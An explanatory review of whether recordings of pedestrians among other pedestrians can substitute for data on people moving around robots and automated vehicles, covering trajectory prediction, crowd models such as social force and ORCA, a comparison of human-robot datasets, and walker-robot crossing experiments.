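# Pedestrian crowd data as a substitute for data on people around robots and automated vehicles

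## How recordings of pedestrians are used to build robots and driverless cars

Pedestrian crowd data are recordings of the paths people take as they walk among other people. A camera above a street or hall films them, and software or a human annotator uses the film to list each person's position at several moments in each second. Engineers use these lists to design robots and automated vehicles (AVs, cars or shuttles that software drives) that have to move among people.

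The makers of a delivery robot that must cross a busy station hall would like to know how people there will walk once the robot is among them. They usually have human-only data, such as film of another hall or a campus path with no robot in it. Often they use it because they cannot get enough human-machine data, which are recordings of people moving near a robot or an automated vehicle. Albeaik, Alsallum and Alrished (2025), in *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group*, studied how walkers keep clear of groups. They expected people to behave differently towards machines, but used human-only data because the recordings of people and autonomous cars were too limited or lacked the labels they needed. How much this substitution matters depends on what the data are for.

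### Four uses of the same recordings

The most common use of pedestrian recordings is predicting how people will move around one another. This task, called trajectory prediction, involves estimating where a person will be in the next few seconds from the recent positions of that person and their neighbours. In the standard test, which *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) follows, a program receives 3.2 seconds of everyone's positions and has to predict the next 4.8 seconds. The data usually come from ETH and UCY, two small datasets of filmed pedestrians. *Bi3* (2026), which describes a newer dataset of people meeting robots, reports that researchers have trained and benchmarked prediction programs extensively on pedestrian-only datasets like these.

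Forecasting how people will respond to the machine is a different task, which *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, note that most prediction methods leave out the machine's own motion. A program that ignores the robot's plan makes the same forecast whether the robot is about to stop or keep going. *INTERACT* (2026) gives this omission as one reason why accurate forecasts have brought only marginal benefit to vehicles that must plan around others' reactions.

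Designers also use the recordings as examples for the machine to copy. Yildirim and Ugur (2022), in *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes*, trace the motive to the idea that people are more comfortable with machines that behave like people. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Merged Motion Planning*, train a robot's planner partly on ETH and UCY, using a recorded pedestrian in place of the robot. They acknowledge that this assumes human-like movement. A looser form of copying is to derive rules from the data. Albeaik and colleagues assume that common behavior is acceptable and rare behavior is not. In two sets of recordings, outsiders respected the space of a walking group in 93% and 91% of cases, so a designer might conclude that a robot should not cut through groups either.

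Finally, the recordings supply simulated people for tests. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated robot that moves at 1.4 metres per second among four pedestrians from UCY. In the scenes meant to contain a conflict, the experimenters shift one pedestrian's recorded path so that it crosses the robot's. The pedestrians replay recorded movements, so they cannot react to the robot. Francis, Pérez-D’Arpino and colleagues pointed out in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2025) that replayed pedestrians stop being realistic as soon as the robot departs from the original scene. In human-only data, the original scene contained no robot at all. Alternatively, a formula such as the social force model or ORCA can move the simulated people. Eight of the thirteen simulators that Francis and colleagues tabulate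 use one or both of these formulas.

### What the recordings measure and what the designer needs

Write $y$ for the path a person takes over the next few seconds, $s$ for the situation so far (the walls, and where everyone has been), and $m$ for the path a neighbour takes over those same seconds. In human-only data the neighbour is always a person, so the data support an estimate of

$$p_{\text{human}}(y \mid s, m).$$

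The robot's designer needs

$$p_{\text{machine}}(y \mid s, \mathrm{do}(m)),$$

the probability that the person takes path $y$ if the robot takes path $m$. The "do", a notation from causal statistics, marks that the robot sets $m$ by its own choice. Using pedestrian data for the robot means putting the upper expression in place of the lower one, and there are two ways for this to go wrong.

One problem is that the machine may move in a way that no person in the recordings does. *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that people feel comfortable with a robot moving at roughly 0.25 to 0.38 metres per second, compared with a walking speed of about 1 metre per second. Few pedestrians move as slowly as a robot built to that finding, so the recordings hold few or no cases at the relevant $m$, and a model's output there is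 extrapolation.

The other is changed response, in which the machine moves just as a person might but people respond differently because it is a machine. For example, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, found that walkers preferred to give way to a robot even when they were likely to pass first, which they did not do with another person.

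Unfamiliar motion and changed responses are both forms of distribution shift, a difference between the situations or responses in the training data and those the machine meets in use. A designer can reduce unfamiliar motion by preventing the robot from moving in ways people do not, or by filming people who walk at the robot's speed. But recordings that contain only people, however many there are, cannot show whether pedestrians respond differently to a machine.

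Recordings of pedestrians also make it hard to tell what effect an action has, and recordings of people around machines have the same problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that observational data record outcomes only for the actions somebody took, not for the other possible actions. Suppose a recording shows one walker speeding up while another slows down. The second may have yielded to the first, or the second may have been slowing anyway and the first took the gap. A program trained on many such pairs may learn that speeding up goes together with others yielding, which is a poor reason for a robot to speed up. Ma and colleagues want causal claims to rest on explicit assumptions, supported where possible by controlled experiments or interactive simulation. Experiments help because a researcher can fix the robot's path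 in advance, so the walker's behaviour cannot have caused it.

Even prediction programs that take the machine's plan into account can easily substitute data on how people respond to each other for data on how they respond to machines. The 2021 model was trained with the true future paths of some of the recorded agents as extra input. *INTERACT* gives an existing predictor a similar ability without retraining it. Both methods let a vehicle compare its options before acting, which is useful. But they predict what agent B will do if the vehicle takes action X from what similar agents did when a recorded road user took action X. If those road users were all human, the prediction describes how B would respond to a human rather than to an automated vehicle.

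These failures affect the four uses to different degrees. Forecasting how people move among themselves is the least exposed, since the neighbours really are people, at least while the robot is too far away to affect them. Forecasts of how people respond to the machine can fail both because it moves in unfamiliar ways and because people may respond differently to a machine than to a person. Having the robot copy pedestrians makes its motion more familiar but leaves open how people will respond to it. A replay test makes the strongest assumption, that $y$ does not depend on the robot at all.

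Designers of working robots have long made that last assumption. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes RHINO and MINERVA, two museum guide robots of the late 1990s that treated visitors as non-reactive obstacles, which move but take no account of the robot. They served thousands of tour requests, but robots of this kind tend to block people's way. They also sometimes fall into a "reciprocal dance", in which the robot fails to predict the person and makes a surprising move, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two dither in front of each other.

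### Measuring forecasts and near-collisions

Researchers usually score a forecast with two numbers. If $\hat y_t$ is the predicted position at frame $t$, $y_t$ the true one and $T$ the number of frames, then

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert .$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last frame. The simplest forecast, the constant-velocity model, assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. If a walker instead drifts sideways at a steady quarter of a metre per second, the model's FDE over the standard twelve frames is 1.2 metres and its ADE is 0.65 metres. Both errors compare the forecast with what the person did when filmed, so a good score on human-only data is evidence of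 how well a model predicts people among other people, but not direct evidence of how well it predicts the same people around a robot.

Time to collision measures danger rather than accuracy. It is the number of seconds until two agents would touch if both kept their present velocity. If the agents are modelled as discs, with $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ the position and velocity of one centre relative to the other and $R$ the sum of the radii, time to collision is the smallest $t\ge 0$ for which $\lVert \mathbf{p}+\mathbf{v}t\rVert = R$. If no such $t$ exists, the agents are not on a collision course. Two people of radius 0.3 metres who approach head-on at 1.3 metres per second each, with six metres between their centres, have a time to collision of about two seconds. Mirsky and colleagues similarly define a "conflict" as a situation that ends in a collision unless at least one party changes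 speed or direction.

### Two formulas for how people avoid each other

In 1995 two physicists, Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed that a walker moves as if forces were acting on him or her. For walker $i$,

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}_i}{dt}=\frac{v_i^{0}\,\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{v}_i}{\tau_i}+\sum_{j}\mathbf{F}_{ij}+\text{(walls, attractions, chance)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the walker's preferred velocity, and the actual velocity $\mathbf{v}_i$ equals it up to a maximum speed. The fraction pulls the walker towards the desired speed $v_i^0$ in the direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the goal, with a relaxation time $\tau_i$ of half a second. Each $\mathbf{F}_{ij}$ pushes the walker away from a neighbour $j$, and the push fades exponentially with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's parameters, the push from a person standing in the way is about 0.25 metres per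 second squared at a distance of one metre and about 1.3 at half a metre. The push is halved for neighbours outside the walker's 200-degree field of view.

The walkers in their simulations have different desired speeds, but the same repulsion constants apply to every pair, although the notation would allow a different repulsion for each. If a designer adds a robot to such a crowd as one more walker, the simulated people avoid it exactly as they would a person. To model a different reaction, the designer has to supply a different force and fit it to data on people around machines.

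Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg and colleagues presented in 2011, comes from research on teams of robots. Suppose agents A and B are on course to collide within some chosen number of seconds. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent this, and $\mathbf{n}$ the direction of that change. A may then choose any velocity $\mathbf{v}$ that satisfies

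$$\bigl(\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u})\bigr)\cdot\mathbf{n}\;\ge\;0,$$

and takes the one closest to the velocity it would have liked. In words, A makes at least half of the necessary change. B applies the mirror image of the rule and makes the other half. If avoiding the collision takes a sideways change of 0.4 metres per second, each contributes 0.2.

The factor of one half assumes that the agents are alike and that avoidance is reciprocal, so A relies on the other agent to make half of the change needed to avoid a collision. This assumption holds when all the robots run ORCA, and the method can then guarantee that they do not collide. Pedestrians do not follow ORCA, so a robot may make its half of the change while the person does not make the other half. Mirsky and colleagues note that models from multi-robot research usually assume identical agents, so anyone who applies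 them to pedestrians has to reason about agents whose behaviour differs and may be unknown.

### The case for using pedestrian data anyway

The substitution has some justification. Pedestrians are very good at what the robot is trying to do. In *Towards Rich, Portable, and Large-Scale Pedestrian Data Collection*, Wang, Biswas and colleagues (2022) call it a generally accepted assumption that people are experts at getting through crowds while keeping to social norms. Recordings of pedestrians can also help correct a mistake in robots. A robot that expects no cooperation may find no safe way through a dense crowd and stop altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Film of pedestrians often captures people making room for each other, and some researchers have used it to show that a robot does better when it anticipates how people will react to its moves.

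The data are also comparatively easy to collect. Wang and colleagues filmed an atrium from its upper floors with three portable cameras, and tracking software labelled 91.8% of the pedestrians automatically. *ACME* (2026), which presents a dataset from robots, describes robot data as more realistic for the purpose but human behaviour data as much richer and more plentiful. One reason is that a recording session usually includes one robot and several people.

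Human-machine data can also mislead, because people who have rarely seen a robot may stop to look at it or deliberately get in its way. Wang and colleagues pushed their sensors through the crowd on a cart partly to avoid this novelty effect. Where robots have become ordinary, recordings made without a robot could be a better guide to people's behavior than recordings of today's curious bystanders, though this is a guess that nobody can check yet.

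Geometry is another reason to expect data on pedestrians to apply to robots. Time to collision depends on positions, velocities and sizes, so the calculation is the same whether a person or a robot is approaching. Helbing and Molnár's simulated pedestrians have no strategy and no information about each other beyond position and motion, yet they form lanes on a busy walkway and take turns going through a narrow door in bursts, as real crowds do. If so much of walking follows from where the bodies are, a good part of it should carry over to a machine of similar size and speed. This seems right for whether people steer around an obstacle, but it is less convincing for who goes first or how much room people leave, because a pedestrian may well care whether the other party is a person or a machine.

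Results from Lee and colleagues suggest how recordings of pedestrians and recordings of people around robots might be used together. They tested three planners on two sets of human-robot recordings. Planners trained only on other datasets strayed from the recorded robot's path by roughly two to four times as much, on average, as planners trained only on the target recordings. The use of human-only data doesn't explain the whole gap, since some of the other datasets included robots and the datasets came from different places. But when the team merged models trained on the other datasets and fine-tuned the result on the target recordings, the average error was lower than with target-only training in all six comparisons.

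Francis and colleagues write that recordings of pedestrians "might suffice" for deciding how a robot should move if it is supposed to behave as a human does. If it is supposed to behave differently, they recommend recording robots. They also report that many researchers think no good enough model yet exists of how people will react to a robot.

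## What recordings of people around machines exist

Researchers have published more than a dozen datasets in which people move near a robot or another vehicle, ranging from a few minutes to tens of hours long. The makers of a delivery robot for a busy station hall would want a dataset with a robot that steers itself, members of the public going about their own business, and a checked record of where everybody walked. Few of the published datasets have all three.

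### The pedestrian recordings most projects start from

ETH and UCY, the standard datasets for trajectory prediction, together contain less than an hour of video. In *TBD Pedestrian Data Collection*, Wang, Sato and colleagues (2023) attribute the datasets' popularity partly to their position labels, which people checked and which are in metres rather than pixels. That suits robots, which also plan in metres.

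*THÖR-MAGNI* (Schreiter, Rodrigues de Almeida and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that social interactions play only a minor role in shaping the paths in the two datasets. The datasets can therefore teach a designer less about how people make room for each other than the number of paths suggests.

The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger. *A Survey on Human-aware Robot Navigation* (2021) describes it as 60 videos of eight campus scenes, filmed from above, with labels for pedestrians, skateboarders, cars, buses and golf carts. People encounter vehicles in the videos, but not robots. *Top-view Trajectories* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that so few pedestrians are near the vehicles that they hardly interact with each other.

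### Robots that a person steers

In many recordings of robots among people, someone steers the robot by remote control. One example is JRDB, about an hour of data from a university campus, made mainly to help robots detect and track people. *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, by Karnan, Nair and colleagues, describes a larger one, meant to give robots examples of polite driving to copy. Four people with joysticks, two of whom co-wrote the paper, drove a four-legged Spot and a small wheeled Jackal around the University of Texas at Austin at busy times, including near the football stadium on game days. The dataset has 138 drives with the joystick commands and tags such as "Overtaking" or "Blind Corner", but no labels showing where the people were.

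When a person drives the robot, the recordings partly reflect how that person drives. Karnan and colleagues took sixteen drives by two operators along the same campus road and used twelve of them to train a program to identify the operator from ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick commands. On the other four drives, the program was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Four drives is a small test, but they conclude that there is more than one polite way to drive a robot.

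The result also illustrates the main problem with teleoperation, which is that a human makes the robot's decisions. People nearby may respond to the robot's body, so the data can help show whether they treat a machine differently from a person. But a human operator can notice a pedestrian's glance, guess where she is heading and slow down in time, while the robot's own software may do none of this. The recordings therefore contain few examples of the hesitations and misjudgements that a robot will make when it later drives itself. With SCAND, even the response to the body is uncertain, because the operator always walked about two metres behind the robot, in view of passers-by.

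Bu and Ju (2024), in *SSUP-HRI*, made more effort to hide the operators. They sent two rubbish bins on wheels around Astor Place, a plaza in New York, for two hours a day over five days. The operators had to keep the bins in sight, so they sat in the plaza and hid their controllers or wore sunglasses. In about 15 hours of video from the bins, Bu and Ju found 274 interactions. In 118 of them, people were getting rid of rubbish, and they often waved it or held it up to call a bin over. The dataset is good for studying how people signal to a robot when they want something from it. It is less useful for studying how people walk past one, because the labels give the time and a description of each interaction but no paths.

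The robot in the TBD dataset hardly looks like a robot. For the second, larger batch of recordings, Wang and colleagues replaced their sensor cart with a robotic suitcase, which a researcher pushed through the same atrium. As with the cart, they wanted to avoid curious reactions. The suitcase's sensors recorded the crowd from a robot's viewpoint, but passers-by saw a person with a suitcase, so their paths are evidence of how people respond to a person.

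### Robots that follow a program

In THÖR, the robot follows a fixed path, so it needs no human driver. *The Magni Human Motion Dataset* (2022) describes the recording, in which nine people in tracking helmets walked around a laboratory for about an hour, alone and in groups. The robot changed neither its speed nor its route for anybody. This is an advantage for measuring how people respond, since the walkers cannot have influenced the robot. Karnan and colleagues count it as a weakness of the dataset because such a robot shows no social awareness.

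THÖR-MAGNI, the successor to THÖR, has 40 participants and 3.5 hours of data. Participants drew cards to find out which part of the room to go to next, and some also carried boxes or buckets. The robot stood still for 96 of the 208 minutes. An experimenter steered it for another 64, and Schreiter and colleagues had told the participants that a person was steering. For the remaining 48, it drove partly by itself, while an experimenter set its goals and could stop it.

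HuRoN is much larger, and its robot drove itself. Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023) collected it for *SACSoN*, using a robot on a Roomba vacuum-cleaner base that drove around five office environments on 24 days. The robot covered 58.7 kilometres in 75 hours and had over 4,000 interactions with people. It called a remote operator only when it got stuck. For half of the data, the researchers trained the robot to approach people, because otherwise it met too few of them at close range.

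Hirose and colleagues trained several versions of a program that predicts where a person will go, given the robot's planned path. The version trained only on encounters simulated with Helbing and Molnár's social force model had a mean squared error of 0.0147. Training on ordinary recordings from the robot reduced this to 0.0099, and training on recordings in which the robot approached people reduced it to 0.0084. Adding the simulated encounters to the best recordings helped only slightly. This suggests that a pedestrian formula is a poor substitute for data from the actual robot, although the recordings had an advantage because they came from the same robot and the same kind of place as the test.

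HuRoN contains few groups of people, and every scene is in an office building. Software estimated people's positions from the robot's camera images, which is less reliable than motion capture or labels checked by a person. People may also react differently to a robot that seeks them out than to one that is just passing through.

### Vehicles in crowds

Recordings of cars and pedestrians are plentiful, but most come from roads where traffic rules determine much of how both move. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Pedestrian-Vehicle Mixed Environments* (2023), a review, found fewer datasets from less regulated places, such as campuses and streets that cars and pedestrians share. Yang and colleagues filmed two of these datasets from a drone.

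The DUT dataset contains drone recordings of students at Dalian University of Technology in China walking out of class and meeting cars, either at a crossing without traffic lights or in a shared space near a roundabout. Because the drone flew too high for anyone to notice, the behaviour is natural. The cars were regular campus traffic, so DUT provides evidence about conventional cars in crowds but not about automated ones.

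For CITR, members of a laboratory at Ohio State University walked back and forth across a car park. In 26 of the 38 clips a golf cart drove across their path, towards them or up behind them, and the other 12 had no vehicle. Yang and colleagues kept the walkers, starting points, destinations and surroundings the same, so that researchers can attribute differences between the clips to the cart. Most datasets don't allow this comparison. CITR is small, though, with about 340 paths, and the walkers were colleagues following instructions. They walked at 1.24 metres per second on average, compared with 1.38 in Dalian, perhaps because they were more relaxed than students coming out of class. Yang and colleagues published average speeds for each dataset as a whole but did not report how the cart changed people's paths.

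The table compares the main datasets. A "path" is the recorded route of one pedestrian. Papers give different counts for the older datasets, and the counts here for ETH, UCY and JRDB come from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Size | Place | Machine and who controlled it | Labels of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 25 minutes, 650 paths | Campus and street | None | Positions in metres, checked by people |
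| UCY | 16.5 minutes, 786 paths | Campus, park and street | None | Positions in metres, checked by people |
| Stanford Drone | 5 hours | Campus | Cars, buses and golf carts, no robot | Positions in pixels |
| JRDB | 62 minutes, 260 paths | Campus, indoors and outdoors | One robot, remote control | Positions in metres, checked by people |
| SCAND | 8.7 hours, 138 robot drives | Campus, indoors and outdoors | Two robots, joystick from two metres behind | None, only tags for situations |
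| THÖR | 1 hour, over 600 paths | Laboratory | One robot on a fixed path | Motion capture |
| THÖR-MAGNI | 3.5 hours, 40 people | Laboratory | One robot, standing still, remote-controlled or partly autonomous | Motion capture, with gaze for 16 people |
| TBD | 12.7 hours, 11,716 paths | University atrium | Cart or suitcase pushed by a person, present for 4.4 hours | Positions in metres, checked by people |
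| HuRoN | 75 hours, over 4,000 interactions | Offices | One type of robot, autonomous | Software estimates from the robot's cameras |
| SSUP-HRI | 15 hours, 274 interactions | New York plaza | Two bins, operators who hid their role | Descriptions of interactions |
| *Bi3* | 10.5 hours, 74 people | Two laboratories | Two robots, autonomous | Motion capture and questionnaires |
| *ACME* | 29.35 hours from robots, 43.5 hours from above | Eight sites in five countries | Seven robots, remote control or guided by hand | Positions in metres, checked by people |
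| DUT | 28 clips, 1,793 paths | Campus | Ordinary cars | Software tracks from drone film |
| CITR | 38 clips, about 340 paths | Car park | Golf cart in 26 clips | Software tracks from drone film |

### Why there are so few

Bu and Ju give two reasons for the shortage of recordings: mobile robots were not yet common in public spaces when they wrote, and collecting data with real robots is inefficient.

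A robot can also run for a long time without producing much data that is useful for studying people. Karnan and colleagues list a dataset from two CoBots, indoor robots that drove themselves for about 260 hours. The dataset contains mainly laser scans and the robots' own positions, so anyone who wants to study the people would first have to find them in the data.

Close encounters are also rare, because public places usually have plenty of room and people who can keep well away from a robot often do. A team at the University of Sydney drove a car with sensors around its campus every week for more than a year. *Probabilistic Crowd GAN* (2020) used 17 scenarios selected from all those drives to study crowds around a single vehicle. Other researchers might have selected more, but most of a long recording can be of little use for a particular question.

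Labelling takes a lot of work even with good software. For the second batch of TBD, tracking software followed 95.1% of the pedestrians correctly. An expert still needed about 30 hours to check the 626 minutes of data and correct the errors, or nearly three hours for each hour of recording. This helps explain why large datasets such as SCAND and HuRoN have no checked labels of people.

Privacy rules limit what researchers can share. Under their own institutions' rules, two of the eight teams that made *ACME* could publish their images unchanged, three had to blur faces, and three had to cover people's whole bodies. Covering a body hides the gaze and posture that a robot might use to predict what someone will do next, so the teams added computer estimates of each person's pose. Schreiter and colleagues release the video from their robot's cameras only on request.

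Companies probably hold much of the best data. Every robot dataset in the table comes from universities, research institutes or a museum. Firms with delivery robots or driverless taxis on the streets must record far more encounters than any of these, but they publish little of that data. Some driving datasets, such as nuScenes and Argoverse 2, are public, but Wang and colleagues point out that pedestrians appear in such datasets only to a limited extent, on sidewalks or at crosswalks. By contrast, *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) reports that SiT, which a robot recorded in the streets and hallways of Seoul, has substantially more close encounters than several driving datasets.

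### Missing comparisons and missing opinions

To find out what difference a robot makes, a researcher needs recordings of the same place without it. Wang and colleagues took three prediction programs trained on ETH and UCY and ran them on the atrium recordings. For people who were moving, all three made larger errors than on ETH and UCY, and the best program's average displacement error rose from 0.25 to 0.30 metres. The atrium had no self-driving robot, but the building and the people were new to the programs. If the same programs did badly on recordings from a robot, the cause might therefore be the robot or just the new place.

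Few datasets let researchers compare how people behave with and without a machine present. CITR does for a golf cart, and *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) does for a robot, with recordings from two outdoor sites with no robot, a stationary robot and a moving robot. In THÖR-MAGNI the robot is always in the room, so the closest baseline is a stationary robot. TBD has about eight hours of recordings without the cart or suitcase and more than four with it. But a person was always pushing it, so the comparison would show more about how people react to someone pushing a cart or suitcase than about how they react to robots.

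Most datasets also lack any record of what people thought of the robot. A path shows that someone stepped aside, but not whether they minded. *Bi3* compares sixteen datasets and lists only its own as recording users' impressions. This is slightly unfair to Schreiter and colleagues, who asked participants how safe, likeable and trustworthy they found the robot. But they asked only at the end of a session, so the answers are hard to connect to particular encounters.

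### How far the newest datasets help

*Bi3*, from May 2026, replaces the human driver with autonomous controllers and adds people's opinions. Pairs of people built towers from blocks while a robot crossed the same space, which was only 3.5 metres square, so the people and the robot kept getting in each other's way. Each pair met five controllers in turn and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Some controllers ignored people or treated them as fixed obstacles, while others predicted their movements.

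Three of the controllers moved the robot in similar ways but made quite different impressions on the people who answered the questionnaires. The one that used a prediction program trained on ETH/UCY data received the most positive comments and the fewest negative ones. In Toulouse it also had the highest average score for competence and the lowest for discomfort, but in Michigan it had the lowest for competence and the highest for discomfort. These differences are small compared with the spread of the answers, and only 17 people in Michigan shared theirs. The two sites also used different robots, one weighing 24.5 kilograms and the other 226.8, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the robot from that of the country. At best this is weak evidence that a predictor trained on human-only data can make a robot pleasant to be around. The setting was also unusual, since neither robot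 could go faster than 0.3 metres per second.

*ACME*, from July 2026, makes up for the weaknesses of *Bi3*. Its robots moved through real crowds on seven campuses and in a science museum, and overhead cameras provided about 72,000 checked paths, roughly fifty times as many as ETH and UCY together. The recordings also span several countries, which matters because people tend to keep to the right in the United States, Spain and Germany but to the left in Singapore and Japan. A robot that learned from recordings in one country could pick the wrong side in another.

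But people still made the robots' decisions. Most operators stayed as far away as they safely could, so the robot would seem to be driving itself. For the suitcase robots, which account for about 10 of the 29 hours, a person walked along and guided the machine by hand. Operators could also discard a run if a hardware problem made the robot behave erratically. Discarding those runs makes sense for a collection of good examples, but it removes some of the robot behaviour that a designer would most like to see people respond to.

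None of the datasets in the table combines an autonomous robot in a public place with checked labels and a matching period without the robot. Researchers have also been slow to move beyond ETH and UCY. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*, from May 2026, adds recordings from a robot on a campus in Linz to those datasets and uses the robot's own path as an input. Two months later, *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* still took all its pedestrians from UCY. The *ACME* teams have made switching easier by also releasing their paths in the ETH and UCY format, which existing prediction programs can load directly.

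## A walker crossing the path of a robot

Few datasets record the same place with and without a robot, so the clearest evidence on whether people respond differently to a robot comes from controlled experiments. Vassallo and colleagues ran two in the same gymnasium, with the same wheeled robot crossing a person's path at right angles. In the first experiment, the robot ignored the walkers, who often gave way to it even when they were on course to pass first. In the second, the robot followed the avoidance rules that people use with each other, and walkers did this far less often.

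### How two people cross

Vassallo and colleagues took their comparison data from earlier studies of pairs of people rather than testing pairs themselves. They relied above all on *Minimal predicted distance* (2012), whose crossing angle, positions and speeds they imitated in their first experiment. That study found that two walkers adjust their motion only when they would otherwise pass within about a metre of each other. In a follow-up, *Collision avoidance between two walkers* (2013), Olivier, Marin and colleagues measured how much each person does to avoid the collision. Thirty people walked in pairs from one corner of a 15-metre square to the opposite corner, so that their paths crossed in the middle. Walls hid them from each other until both had reached their normal speed. Olivier and colleagues analysed the 260 of 420 usable crossings in which the two would have come within a metre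 of each other if neither had changed speed or direction.

Both walkers helped to avoid the collision, with the one who passed second contributing 56.8% of the extra distance on average and the one who passed first 43.2%. ORCA's equal split is therefore close to what two people do. The walkers differed more in how they adjusted than in how much. The one passing second mainly slowed down at first and turned later, while the one passing first mostly turned. They began adjusting about three seconds before they were closest and had nearly finished 1.6 seconds before that point.

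Whoever was slightly ahead when the two first saw each other nearly always went first, with "almost no inversion" of the crossing order. According to Vassallo and colleagues, *Influence of Person- and Situation-Specific Characteristics on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (Knorr, Willacker and colleagues, 2016) shows that who will go first can be predicted with 95% confidence 2.5 metres before the crossing, even before either person has adjusted.

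### Measuring who is ahead

The minimal predicted distance is how close two agents would come if both kept their present speed and direction. Olivier and colleagues introduced it in *Minimal predicted distance*. Vassallo and colleagues gave it a sign, which is positive if the person would reach the crossing point first and negative if the robot would. For paths that cross at right angles, the signed minimal predicted distance is

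$$\text{smpd}=\frac{d_r v_p-d_p v_r}{\sqrt{v_p^2+v_r^2}},$$

where $d_p$ and $d_r$ are the distances of the person and the robot from the crossing point, and $v_p$ and $v_r$ are their speeds. A positive value can be read as the size of the walker's lead.

Suppose the person is 4.0 metres from the crossing point, the robot is 4.4 metres from it, and both move at 1.4 metres per second. Then

$$\text{smpd}=\frac{4.4\times1.4-4.0\times1.4}{\sqrt{1.4^2+1.4^2}}\approx 0.28\text{ m}.$$

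The person is ahead, but after three seconds the two centres would be 28 centimetres apart. The robot in the gymnasium measured 45 by 40 centimetres, so the person and the robot would collide.

The person can solve this by speeding up or slowing down. To pass first with 0.8 metres between the centres, the person must speed up by about 0.27 metres per second. To let the robot pass first with the same clearance, the person must slow down by about 0.44 metres per second. Slowing down takes the larger change because the person would otherwise pass first, so the measure has to fall to zero before it can grow again on the other side.

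### A robot that drives straight on

In the first experiment, seven volunteers, six of them men, walked towards a target through a gate in a two-metre-high wall. The robot crossed their path beyond the gate. The robot was 1.42 metres tall, weighed 25 kilograms and drove in a straight line at 1.4 metres per second, whatever the walker did. The researchers measured each person's speed on the way to the gate and used it to time the robot's start, with a random offset of up to 0.6 seconds either way.

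In 174 of the 243 trials, the walker was ahead when the robot reached its steady speed. The walker still gave way in 70 of those trials (40% of them, and 29% of all trials). The robot was ahead in the other 69 trials and passed first in all of them.

Walkers who gave up a lead over the robot went from a median of 0.29 metres ahead to 0.58 metres behind. They changed the predicted distance by 0.90 metres, about twice as much as walkers who were behind from the start. Walkers who kept a lead of less than a metre changed it by only 0.07 metres. Those who gave up a lead were therefore choosing the option that took more effort, which almost never happens between two people.

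In other ways, walkers treated the robot much as they would a person. They adjusted little when the predicted distance was already above a metre, and they finished adjusting well before the crossing. A designer using human-only data would have correctly predicted when people start to avoid a robot, but not who goes first. This mistake also affects forecasts of position. If the walker in the example slows to 1.05 metres per second, the signed distance becomes −0.56 metres, close to the median for those who gave way. After three seconds, that walker is about a metre short of the position predicted by the constant-velocity model.

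Vassallo and colleagues suggest three reasons why passing in front of the robot may have felt dangerous. The participants did not know how the robot was controlled or where it was going. They had little experience with such machines, but they avoid bumping into other people every day and may expect them to cooperate. The robot also looked heavy and metallic, and a collision could have hurt their legs.

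### A robot that follows the human rule

This experiment could not show whether participants gave way because the robot was a machine or because it did not adjust to them, as people in the earlier studies had adjusted to each other. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018), in *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, therefore programmed the same robot to adjust to the walker. Two metres before the crossing point, it turned to pass behind a walker who had been ahead at first sight, or in front of one who had been behind.

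Ten new volunteers, eight of them men, completed 279 usable trials. Walkers were ahead in 166 and gave way in 22 of those (13%, or 8% of all trials). Three walkers who started behind passed first, and the researchers set these trials aside as outliers. People also needed a smaller lead before they would go first, about 0.4 metres with the robot that followed the human rule compared with about 0.8 metres with the passive robot. When they led the rule-following robot by 0.39 to 0.74 metres, they kept their lead in 94% of trials.

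The drop from 40% to 13% understates the difference between the two experiments, because they used different starting distances. Many walkers in the first experiment had leads of more than a metre and so had nothing to avoid. Leaving out those trials reduces the 174 to about 111, and walkers gave way in 63% of them. The second experiment was meant to produce only leads of up to 0.9 metres, so its 13% already describes close encounters. The comparison is still rough, because the researchers measured the lead when the robot reached steady speed in the first experiment and when the walker first saw the robot in the second.

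The robot had the same wheels, weight and metal body in both experiments. If people gave way to it simply because it was a machine, they should have done so about as often in the second experiment. Much of the difference therefore probably came from how the robot moved. This would help designers who rely on human-only data, since they can change a robot's motion much more easily than what people think of robots. Vassallo and colleagues go further and conclude that robots should follow human interaction rules, but whether robots should copy people in general depends on much more than crossing order.

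### How far the robot's motion explains the result

By turning, the robot changed the situation as well as the impression it made. A walker who is ahead has little reason to give way to a robot that is already turning to pass behind. The participants might therefore have treated the robot like a person, or they might have kept walking because it was getting out of the way. The two explanations lead to much the same forecast for a robot that always makes room in time, but to different forecasts for one that moves like a person most of the time and sometimes fails to make room.

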